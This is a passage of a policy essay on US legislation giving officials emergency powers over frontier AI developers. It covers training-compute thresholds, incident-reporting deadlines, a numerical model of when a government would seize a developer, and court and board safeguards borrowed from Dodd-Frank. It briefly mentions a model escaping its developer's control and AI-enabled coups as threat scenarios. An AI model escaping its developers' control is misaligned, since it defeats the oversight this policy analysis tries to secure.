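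The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a developer could match today's threshold model next year with a third of the computation and fall outside the law. Anthropic's proposal closes much of this gap by starting at 10^25 operations and covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research, regardless of revenue. But it gives them 15 days to report a serious incident, which is too long if a model is improving its successor within days. An employee's ability to stop a run would then matter more than the secretary's power to sign an order.

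### Too early, or for the wrong reasons

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the Hawley bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason (2025) reported. Emergency powers strengthen that worry because officials can use them quickly and on evidence that few people see. The FRONTIER Act adds to it by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Read literally, this allows an emergency order whenever a material risk of disaster exists, even if no disaster is near. A secretary eager to intervene could claim that any model with strong hacking skills poses such a risk.

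Others think the same bill is too timid. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that a model's escape from its developer's control would be reportable even if it did no harm, but the government could still act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and so has a stake in the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Small, early remedies would also make abuse less tempting, because officials who could order a repair would have less excuse to order a shutdown.

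Preparation can even make a seizure more likely if it lowers the cost of a takeover. The government in the earlier example has a 70% chance of seizing a developer, at a cost of 3, and control is worth 10. It expects its chance to fall to 40%, so it tries to seize the developer at once. If inspectors and a standing legal power would keep its chance at 65% after the jump, waiting is worth up to 4.15, against 4 for acting now, so the government bargains. But if the same preparations also cut the cost of a takeover from 3 to 1, acting now is worth 6 and waiting at most 5.95, so the government again tries to seize the developer. A good law would therefore protect the government's future ability to act while keeping the cost of a takeover high, for example by requiring compensation for owners, a public statement of reasons and a judge's approval.

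A takeover needs stricter safeguards than a halt, because it gives an official the use of the developer's best systems, and with them the means of the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A halt only stops a model from running, so one named person could reasonably have the power to order one for a few days. Dodd-Frank offers a stricter pattern for a takeover. Before the government can seize a failing financial giant under the law's special procedure, which officials had still not used 15 years after it passed, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and, in most cases, two thirds of the deposit insurer's board must recommend it. The treasury secretary must then agree after consulting the president. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to rule, and if the judge misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead. For AI, Congress could let a freeze on the weights take effect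 by default but make the transfer of control wait for the judge's ruling.

End dates need the same care. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, because renewal takes only a signature. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding every 90 days, but the same secretary would make it, and the sponsors' summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals. Forethought's multinational project would rest on an interim agreement so that its members would have to decide again. If a takeover lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it, those who wanted to keep control would have to win that vote. Congress would also have to settle beforehand who gets the weights back.
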